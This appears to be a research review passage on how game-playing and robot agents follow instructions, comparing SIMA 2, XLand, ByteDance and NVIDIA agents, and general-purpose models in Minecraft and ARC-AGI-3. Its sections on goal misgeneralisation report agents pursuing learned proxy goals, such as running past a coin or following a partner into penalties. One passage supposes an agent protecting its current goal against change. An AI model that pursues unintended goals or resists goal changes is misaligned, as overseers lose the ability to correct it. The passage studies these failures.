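Abi Raad and colleagues give the example of a scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot. An agent that understands "cut the carrot" would behave there just like one that has only learned what people do with these objects. Repeating the test would not distinguish the two agents, because both would keep passing.

The solution is to keep the room the same and change the instruction. For example, a researcher could compare

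P(cuts the carrot | "cut the carrot") − P(cuts the carrot | "pick up the board")

Suppose one agent cuts the carrot in 90 per cent of attempts when told to, and in 5 per cent when told to pick up the board instead. The instruction makes a difference of 85 percentage points. For another agent with figures of 90 and 88 per cent, the difference is only 2 points, yet both agents would score 90 per cent on the ordinary test.

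It also matters how the agent fails, which a success rate doesn't record. If it fumbles with the board, it probably understood the instruction but lacked the skill, whereas if it cuts the carrot, it is acting out of habit.

### The direct tests

DeepMind tested its agents' responses to goals in several ways:

| Agent | Test | Separate result published? |
|---|---|---|
| XLand agent | The goal changes in the middle of a match | Yes, as a chart |
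| SIMA | Touching a distractor object counts as immediate failure | No |
| SIMA | A new instruction interrupts the current one | No |
| SIMA 2 | On-screen evidence of success must last several seconds | No |
| SIMA 2 | The agent may take only a limited number of actions after finishing | No |
| SIMA 2 | Each instruction in a sequence arrives when the agent has completed the last one | No |

For the XLand test, Stooke and colleagues chose 500 test tasks with the simplest kind of goal, a single predicate such as being near a certain object. They extended each match by half, to 1,350 steps. The agent received one goal for the first 450 steps, which did not count towards its score, and a different goal for the remaining 900. The other players did nothing. In training, the agent's goal had never changed during a match.

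The researchers compared this agent with a copy whose memory they erased when the goal changed, so the copy approached the new goal as if the match had just begun. If the old goal still influenced the first agent, it should have scored lower than the copy, but the two scores were almost identical.

This is good evidence that the agent's current goal controls its behaviour, but the design of the network made the switch easier. The recurrent memory never receives the goal, which enters only at the later goal-attention stage, so the memory held little of the old goal that could interfere with the new one. The tasks were also simple, so the test does not show how well the agent would abandon a half-finished plan with several conditions, or switch goals while an opponent was getting in its way.

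SIMA's interruption tests were similar in principle. The agent received one instruction and then had to switch to another. SIMA's overall success rate in the research environments included both these tests and those with distractor objects, so it doesn't show how the agent did on either. If a tenth of the tasks involved an interruption, for instance, an agent that never switched could still score up to 90 per cent. The version trained without language scored much lower, which shows that instructions mattered, but not how quickly SIMA responded to a new one.

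For SIMA 2, Google DeepMind added tests of whether the agent recognises that it has finished. For example, an agent told to collect a piece of wood should stop once it has one, even if more trees are nearby.

SIMA 2 learned to stand still from its bridge data. Standing still could therefore mean that it had compared the result with its instruction, or only that it had learned to pause when a message such as "wood collected" appeared. Showing it the same message when it had been given a different task would distinguish the two.

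### Competent agents with the wrong goal

The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles.

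The agent might have learned to go right, or to go to the wall where the coin used to be. To find out, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. It reached this wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time. But the part of the network that predicts reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. The part that chooses actions and the part that predicts reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is a simplification to speak of "the agent's goal".

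Agents sometimes collect the coin without looking for it, because it is in their way. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, the agent earned nearly the same reward even when the coin was invisible. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, similarly warns that its standard agent's 3.63 per cent advantage may simply reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. A little variety was enough to separate "get the coin" from "go right", but the researchers had to know that these were the two goals to separate.

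Training data sometimes leave the intended goal undefined. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. This is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two. Language can supply the missing information. Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned to choose by shape when the explanations in their training mentioned only shape.

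Shah and colleagues' most striking example is closer to XLand. A DeepMind agent trained by RL in a 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It earned reward for a correct visit and lost reward for a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present. The agent learned to follow this partner and to remember the route after the partner had gone.

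The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent still followed it. Over 100 runs with five spheres each, the agent scored far worse than a random policy because following the bad partner brought repeated penalties. Acting at random or doing nothing usually earns 0 or 1. The agent's inputs included the reward it had just received, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

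For comparison, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This failure of ability did little harm. With the bad partner, the agent's skill at crossing difficult terrain made the result worse.

Neither of these agents received a description of its goal, which limits the comparison with DeepMind's instructable agents. The XLand agent trained on about 700,000 games, and a habit such as "always go right" would have failed in most of them. Changing the goal so often has much the same effect as moving the coin. But some ambiguity remains, because all the games can still have something in common. For example, the XLand agent fell into chasms because no training world had contained a place it couldn't escape from.

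The length of training tasks can also affect which goal an agent pursues. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples in a grid while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around, so collecting shields was useful throughout. In episodes of 200 steps, these agents kept collecting shields after most of the monsters had gone, and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on longer episodes. Training on episodes of 100 steps was enough to fix this. The first SIMA learned mainly from instructions that take about ten seconds, so tests of that length could miss a similar problem in longer play.

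### Does pretrained language make an agent more obedient?

SIMA 2 walked to the red house when asked to go to the one "colored like a ripe tomato", which shows that pretrained knowledge can help an agent act on an indirect request. But this is a selected example, and robot models can have such knowledge and still disregard their instructions.

Fei and colleagues gave blank instructions to OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the robot model OpenVLA, on the four groups of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. It did about as well as with normal instructions in the group that involves picking up various objects, and its performance fell significantly only on long tasks. They then changed the target to another object in the same scene, such as from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

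In *LIBERO-PRO*, a robot told to pick up salad dressing sometimes reached for the bottle's usual position without checking that the bottle was there. When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper on empty air. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. In these cases, the robot was ignoring its visual input as well as its instruction.

Another of the benchmark's examples is harder to classify. The robot could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given both tasks in one instruction. It may have ignored half the instruction, or it may have understood all of it but been unable to combine the two movements.

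*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A modified version of the robot model π0 achieved these success rates:

| Group of LIBERO tasks | Success with "do something" |
|---|---|
| Objects in different spatial arrangements | 79.0% |
| Different objects | 96.2% |
| Different goals in the same scene | 5.4% |
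| Long tasks | 69.4% |

The robot averaged 62.5 per cent without being told what to do. As in Fang and colleagues' tests, it needed an instruction mainly when a scene included several tasks, and in those scenes it almost always failed without one.

These models probably learn to use an instruction to the extent that their training requires it. If each training scene comes with only one task, recognising the scene is enough. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models tend to ignore language completely, but that is too strong as a general claim. In their own results, rewording the instructions reduced the original OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5 to 26.8 per cent, which would not have happened if the model ignored language.

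Later models do better on LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues' benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2 per cent success with reworded instructions, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9 per cent for another model. But a model that ignores its instructions can also pass such tests, and *RoboSeed* notes that its result does not show that the model understands all variations in language.

High scores can also come from a separate planner. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a design in which a high-level planner interprets the user's wording, so rephrased instructions never reach the arm's controller. This is a sensible way to build a robot, and Gemini Pro does something similar when it directs SIMA 2. But the planner's interpretation is useful only if the controller follows its instructions.

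Tasks that share a scene are more informative. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) tested a vision-language model that reasons before it acts. With a large amount of reasoning, its LIBERO-only version succeeded in 61.4 per cent of the tasks with different goals in the same scene. It could not plausibly have reached that score by guessing from the scene, so it must have used its instructions. With little reasoning it succeeded in only 18.9 per cent, but its scores fell just as sharply on the other tasks, so it probably became less capable in general rather than worse at following instructions.

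SIMA 2 has advantages over the robot models that fared badly. Its games are open-ended, so players received many different instructions in similar places, and its training rewarded it for following them. It therefore probably disregards instructions less often than OpenVLA-OFT did. But Google DeepMind has not published results for different instructions given from the same saved state, or a count of the failures in which the agent competently did something else. Either would be better evidence of whether SIMA 2 follows instructions than its overall success rate of 65 per cent.

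### What instructed goals reveal about agency

The goals in these tests are short-term. An XLand match normally lasts two minutes, and many SIMA instructions take seconds to carry out. The goals also come from outside the agent, and the researchers can replace them at any time. The results show that an agent can use a goal to choose its actions, but they provide little evidence about whether it has goals of its own that last from one task to the next.

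The XLand experiment can't show whether the agent accepts new goals willingly, because the agent had no warning that its goal would change and no way to prevent it. To test whether an agent would protect its current goal, researchers would need to give it a way to know that a change was coming and a way to stop it.

Some researchers build agents that set their own goals. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) describes work in which an agent forms new goals after noticing a salient event, because of built-in motivations rather than a user's request. During SIMA 2's self-improvement, a separate Gemini model proposes the tasks, so no person writes each one, but SIMA 2 still carries out instructions rather than setting its own goals.

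There is a reasonable case for seeing more agency in these systems. A carpenter who builds a table to order is still an agent, even though the customer decided what to build. By the same reasoning, agency depends on how flexibly a system pursues its goal, not on where the goal came from. In one XLand task, the agent had to arrange three cubes so that the yellow and black ones were not too close together. It moved them around for most of a minute, pausing to look at the result. When it happened on a correct arrangement, it stopped moving the cubes, although it could not see its reward.

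Stooke and colleagues' analysis of the network supports the same conclusion. They could tell from its internal activity whether the goal was satisfied and whether the agent had correctly judged the conditions it was working on, but not the state of conditions that belonged only to other options. The agent was apparently tracking what mattered for its current aim. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* describes goals as internal representations of desired states that can guide action, and the XLand agent comes close to fitting that description.

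The examples of misgeneralisation also support the argument that an agent can acquire a lasting goal that nobody gave it. "Go right" and "follow the partner" were in the agents' weights and persisted across episodes, so researchers could not replace them by changing an input. An instructable agent could have a similar tendency that persists as its instructions change. For example, RL might teach it to seek whatever on-screen message usually marks success. It would then appear to follow its instructions as long as following them produced that message.

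This possibility deserves serious attention, but there is no published evidence of such a tendency in SIMA 2. Shah and colleagues also point out that they designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralisation, so the examples do not show how common it is. A lasting tendency to run to the right is also very different from a goal that an agent plans for and defends.

One could test for lasting goals by leaving an agent in many different games without any instruction and seeing whether it kept working towards the same kind of outcome. A negative result would be hard to interpret for SIMA 2, because it learned in training to stand still when it has nothing left to do.

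## Do other laboratories' agents and general-purpose models show the same pattern?

SIMA 2 combines a pretrained vision-language model with many hours of recorded play. ByteDance and NVIDIA have built similar agents, and their results largely agree with Google DeepMind's. Training on recordings from other games helps an agent play a new one, mostly with skills that many games share.

General-purpose models with no dedicated game training have also improved quickly at games. In 2026, such models finished Minecraft and solved nearly all of a set of puzzle games with hidden rules. But they played through text and code, or in games that waited for each move, so the results do not show that they can act in real time from images as SIMA 2 does.

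### Agents from ByteDance and NVIDIA

ByteDance trained two vision-language models, *Game-TARS* (2025) and *Lumine* (2025), to use a keyboard and mouse. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), an agent from a team led by NVIDIA, has no language input. It takes a single image and outputs the next 16 gamepad actions.

| Agent | Starting point | Recorded play | RL | Result in games it had not trained on |
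|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-TARS | Seed-VL-1.5 or Qwen2.5-VL-7B | More than 20,000 hours, about 500 games | No rewards from games | Beat new human players in two of four web games |
| Lumine | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1,731 hours of Genshin Impact | None | Finished long story missions in two games |
| NitroGen | SigLIP 2 image encoder, no language model | 40,000 hours, more than 1,000 games | None | After fine-tuning, did 10 to 25% better on average than the same network trained from scratch |

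ByteDance calls one stage of Game-TARS's training "reinforcement fine-tuning", but it was closer to imitation. The model wrote a thought and then chose an action, and ByteDance kept the thought for training only if the action matched the human player's. This stage of training therefore never tested whether the model's own action would have worked. All three agents thus achieved their results without the kind of RL that SIMA 2 had, although RL might have improved them further.

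NitroGen's data came from public videos that show a drawing of the player's controller in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. Magne and colleagues trained a separate network to read these drawings, and it identified the buttons correctly in about 96 per cent of frames. They then covered the drawings so that NitroGen couldn't copy its actions from them. Using public videos gave them far more gameplay than they could have recorded themselves, but it was mostly from action games and came without any instructions.

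### Which skills carry over

To test NitroGen in a new game, Magne and colleagues left one game out of its training and then fine-tuned it on a limited number of recordings from that game. They trained an identical network from scratch on the same recordings, with the same amount of computation. In a 3D action role-playing game, with 30 hours of recordings, NitroGen's earlier training improved success by these amounts:

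| Type of task | Relative improvement |
|---|---|
| Combat | 52% |
| Navigation | 25% |
| Tasks specific to the game | 5% |

For example, if the network trained from scratch won 40 per cent of its fights, a 52 per cent relative improvement would bring NitroGen to about 61 per cent. SIMA's skills divided in a similar way. However, the NitroGen experiment measures how useful broad training is as a starting point, not whether the agent can play a new game straight away.

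ByteDance found that training on other games made its agent Game-TARS much better at Minecraft. Adding about 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised its success rate from 42 to 65 per cent. Adding captioned images, questions about images and recordings of other computer tasks raised it to 72 per cent. As in SIMA's comparison with specialists, the agent received more data as well as more varied data, so we can't tell how much the variety helped.

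ByteDance trained Game-TARS on games including Minecraft, and also tested it on unfamiliar ones. It compared the agent's best score in five attempts with the best score among at least four people who were new to the game. A best score shows what the agent is capable of, but not how reliably it plays. In the shooter Doom, a smaller version of Game-TARS scored higher on almost every map than GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading general-purpose models in 2025.

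Lumine's results in new games are more impressive than SIMA 2's because they involve hours of play. After training only on Genshin Impact, Lumine played through the opening chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours, and finished missions lasting 100 minutes in Wuthering Waves. SIMA 2's longest published attempt at a new game covered 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, and a person told it what to do. Lumine began with a general instruction to complete the story, then wrote its own goals as it played.

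However, both games have a lot in common with Genshin Impact, including similar menus, conversations and markers that show the player where to go. Honkai: Star Rail also comes from the same developer. Lumine's results therefore show that an agent can sustain a long task in a similar game, but they don't justify expecting the same in a game with unfamiliar controls and no guidance.

### Learning to act without copying habits

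In Game-TARS's recordings, players repeat their previous action in more than 90 per cent of steps, for example while holding down a key to walk. A network can predict most of these steps correctly by repeating whatever it did last. To discourage this, ByteDance gave repeated actions less weight in training, which minimises

L = −Σₜ ωₜ · log P(aₜ | Hₜ), where ωₜ = (1/2)^(kₜ − 1)

Here aₜ is the player's action, Hₜ is everything that came before it, and kₜ is the number of consecutive steps with the same action. If a player holds a key for four steps, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. When the player presses a different key, the weight returns to 1.

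| Measure | Equal weights | Reduced weights for repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions on recordings | 59% | 47% |
| Correct predictions where the action changed | 12% | 39% |
| Success in combat | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Success with menus | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Success in exploring and handling objects | 44.9% | 46.2% |

The agent got worse at predicting people overall but better at playing. DeepMind's Playhouse researchers had also found that accuracy on recordings was a poor guide to an agent's behaviour. This experiment gives a concrete reason, which is that most of the predictions were easy and the few difficult ones mattered more.

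Habits can also make an agent ignore its instructions. *Game-TARS* describes a model that was told to jump with the up arrow but pressed the space bar, the jump key in most of its training games. ByteDance therefore swapped keys at random in the recordings and described the new controls in the prompt. If X means "move forward", an agent that presses W out of habit is wrong. Like placing the coin at random in CoinRun, this makes the habit fail during training.

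ByteDance also randomly scaled the recorded mouse movements, so the agent had to learn to judge visually how far a movement turns the view. The untuned Gemini models had no such training.

### When reasoning helps

Google DeepMind did not report how SIMA 2 plays with its written reasoning turned off, but ByteDance made this comparison with Game-TARS:

| When the agent reasons | Minecraft success | Doom score | 2048 score | Average tokens per step |
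|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 445 | 22 |
| At every step | 45% | 7.2 | 986 | 68 |
| Only when it chooses to | 63% | 11.5 | 924 | 37 |

Reasoning doubled the score in 2048, a number puzzle in which each move affects later ones, but it slowed the agent down in Doom. The agent also sometimes stopped because it wrongly decided that it had already reached its goal. Reasoning only at some steps was the best compromise, although the agent still did better in Doom with no reasoning at all.

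Lumine also reasons only at some steps. ByteDance tested versions with and without reasoning three times each on the five parts of Genshin Impact's first act. The reasoning version completed 14 of its 15 attempts, and the other completed 10. Without reasoning, the agent often went off to fight an enemy or try a puzzle and then lost track of the story. The reasoning version had also trained on 15 extra hours of annotated play, which may explain part of the difference. The reasoning version finished the whole act in 56 minutes, compared with 78 for new players and 53 for experts.

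In the versions of Lumine that follow short instructions, nearly half of all errors were in understanding the image, such as overlooking a small object on the ground. These were the most common errors, and mistakes in controlling the keyboard and mouse were the least common. Better vision might therefore help an agent like Lumine more than better control.

### How Gemini 4 finished Minecraft

Google DeepMind has itself tested a general-purpose model in Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four agents in a new world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the usual way of completing the game. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, without human help.

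Each agent wrote short JavaScript programs, which Mineflayer, an open-source library, carried out. The agents did not see the screen or use a keyboard. A program might walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. When the program ended, the agent received text about its position, health and belongings, or an error message, and wrote the next program. Half of the programs ran for less than about 34 seconds.

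This interface handled much of the perception and navigation that SIMA 2 has to do itself. Mineflayer listed the blocks and creatures nearby, including blocks hidden behind rock, and an add-on planned routes around obstacles. The agents could also read the dragon's internal state. But Mineflayer has no built-in strategy for playing Minecraft, so the agents had to decide what to do and in what order.

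The agents also had the tools they use for software work, including a code workspace and web search, although Faldor and colleagues found no sign that they searched the web for help. Each agent had a private memory and a shared one, where the team of agents kept coordinates, lessons and useful code. When its conversation became too long, an agent compressed the older parts. SIMA 2, by contrast, can use only a short recent history unless Gemini Pro writes summaries for it.

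The search for the dragon shows how the agents used code. They needed to find an underground stronghold, and a special item, the Eye of Ender, flies towards the nearest one when thrown. One agent threw two from different places and measured each flight every 50 milliseconds. It then solved

p₁ + t₁u₁ = p₂ + t₂u₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the places it threw from, u₁ and u₂ are the directions of flight, and t₁ and t₂ are the unknown distances to the point where the two lines cross. The answer was 43 metres from the room they were looking for and 1.3 kilometres from their village. Someone playing from the screen could use the same method, but would have to judge the directions by eye.

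The agents died 605 times, and 22 per cent of their programs ended in an error. They spent nearly 14 hours trying to defeat the dragon, which kept recovering its health. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that ten crystals were healing it, and the team climbed pillars of dirt to destroy them. Minecraft guides commonly explain what the crystals do, so Gemini's training data probably included this fact well before the agent used it.

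The run is good evidence that general-purpose models can pursue a goal for more than a day, recover from failure and divide up work. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because Faldor and colleagues describe only one run, on Easy difficulty. It also does not show how well Gemini 4 would play a game absent from its training data, which included a great deal of information about Minecraft and Mineflayer.

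Two hobby projects also reported defeating the dragon in 2026. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent used 37 ready-made Minecraft tools on Normal difficulty. Gemini 4's agents had no such tools and wrote their own, including a program that kept a character afloat in water. "Finishing Minecraft" can therefore mean different things, depending on how much of the game a person has already turned into simple commands.

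### Games with hidden rules

Minecraft tests how well a model uses what it already knows, while ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, tests how well it learns an unfamiliar game. Its turn-based puzzle games come with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. AdA also had to discover rules by trial and error, but it always received its goal and had trained on billions of similar tasks.

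ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from two setups. In the standard setup, the model could carry forward only the notes it saved. In the other, the software preserved the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Only notes kept | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
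| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the same "high" setting, keeping the earlier reasoning raised the score by 45 points. With only notes, GPT-6 Astra did much better when it reasoned for longer, but when it could keep its earlier reasoning, reasoning for longer made almost no difference. It also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize describes how the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to plan its moves.

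Other models show a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public ranking had got past the first. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30 to 100 per cent inside an agent system the company built.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives too much credit to the harness, the software surrounding the model. The harness preserved the model's reasoning but did not tell it the rules, so the model still had to work them out. It is fairer to say that a test without this memory underestimated what the model could do. NVIDIA's result is harder to interpret because its system is a more elaborate addition to the model.

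Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent by December 2026 with its reasoning preserved. Tufa Labs won a separate competition for open-source systems that can run offline, with a score of 72.56 per cent. Pretrained models can therefore now discover hidden rules, at least in small puzzle games that give them time to think.

### Why the interface matters

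A success in a game can depend on very different abilities, depending on what the agent receives, what it has to output, and whether the game waits for an answer:

| Agent and game | What it receives | What it outputs | Does the game wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3 | The state of a 2D puzzle | One move at a time | Yes |
| Gemini 4 in Minecraft | Exact information as text | Programs | No, but programs react for it |
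| Game-TARS in web games | Images | Keyboard and mouse | Yes |
| NitroGen in commercial games | Images | Gamepad | Yes |
| Lumine in Genshin Impact | Images | Keyboard and mouse | No |
| SIMA 2 in commercial games | Images | Keyboard and mouse | No |

Pokémon also belongs near the top of this table, because the game mostly waits for the player's input. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed. Earlier runs often gave the model extra help. When Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 2025, software written by an engineer with no ties to Google identified features such as ladders and cave entrances, and separate copies of Gemini with narrower instructions handled navigation and boulder puzzles. The run still took more than 100,000 actions. It showed persistence and planning, but it did not require quick decisions.

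Slow responses can greatly reduce a capable model's performance, as Luo and colleagues' measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol show. A model that needs five seconds to choose an action can act only 12 times a minute. Lumine processes the screen and chooses new actions 300 times a minute, but ByteDance had to make the model about 25 times faster to reach that rate.

Real-time play also creates problems that tests in paused games would not reveal. After Lumine moves the mouse towards a button, the next image it receives may date from just before the movement. A version without memory then moves the mouse again and overshoots, because the image still shows the cursor in its old position. A version that remembers its last action is much less likely to make this mistake.

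Minecraft kept running while the agents were thinking. Gemini 4's programs got around this because a program can check a character's health or position many times a second without calling the model. The model planned, and ordinary code handled the quick reactions. This only works if the code gets precise information about the game, which Mineflayer provided and a commercial game normally doesn't.

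NitroGen is almost the reverse of Gemini 4, which can plan a day of play without seeing the game. NitroGen has only 500 million parameters, cannot follow instructions and gained nothing from seeing more than one past image, yet it can fight and jump in many games. An agent can evidently learn skilled movement without language or planning, so a high score for movement is weak evidence of planning ability, and vice versa.

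### Does acting in a 3D world still need its own training?

Google DeepMind concluded from its 2025 tests of untuned Gemini models that large-scale pretraining alone does not produce competence in 3D worlds. If this means that a general-purpose model can't finish a 3D game without training on recorded play, the Minecraft run shows that this is no longer true.

The narrower claim, that a model needs dedicated training to play in real time from images, still holds. Faldor and colleagues write that playing this way "remains much harder" than their own setup. In Luo and colleagues' tests, a small model trained on gameplay outscored GPT-5.6 Sol when the games ran without pausing. But we can't tell from either result how well Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do with a screen, a keyboard and no game training.

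Running SIMA 2's tests on one of these newer models, first with the game paused while it chooses each action and then without pauses, would help settle the question. If the model did well only with pauses, the remaining obstacle would be its response time, which developers can shorten by using smaller or faster models. If it failed even with unlimited time, it would probably lack the ability to judge distances or control a character, and training on recorded play could still help.

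### Between games and robots

Robots face a harder version of the problem, because no library lists the exact position of every object in a kitchen and objects can move while the robot is thinking. Gemini 4's success through Mineflayer is therefore less relevant to robots than Lumine's ability to act continuously from images. Faldor and colleagues themselves compare their run to long software and business tasks.

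So far, the clearest transfer between robotics and game-playing agents has been of methods, from robots to games. Magne and colleagues adapted NitroGen from GR00T N1, an NVIDIA model for humanoid robots, by removing the parts that process language and the state of the robot's body. Lumine's way of predicting several short actions at once also comes from robotics. ByteDance and NVIDIA measured their agents in games and simulators, so their results do not show whether thousands of hours of play would make a robot better at handling physical objects.
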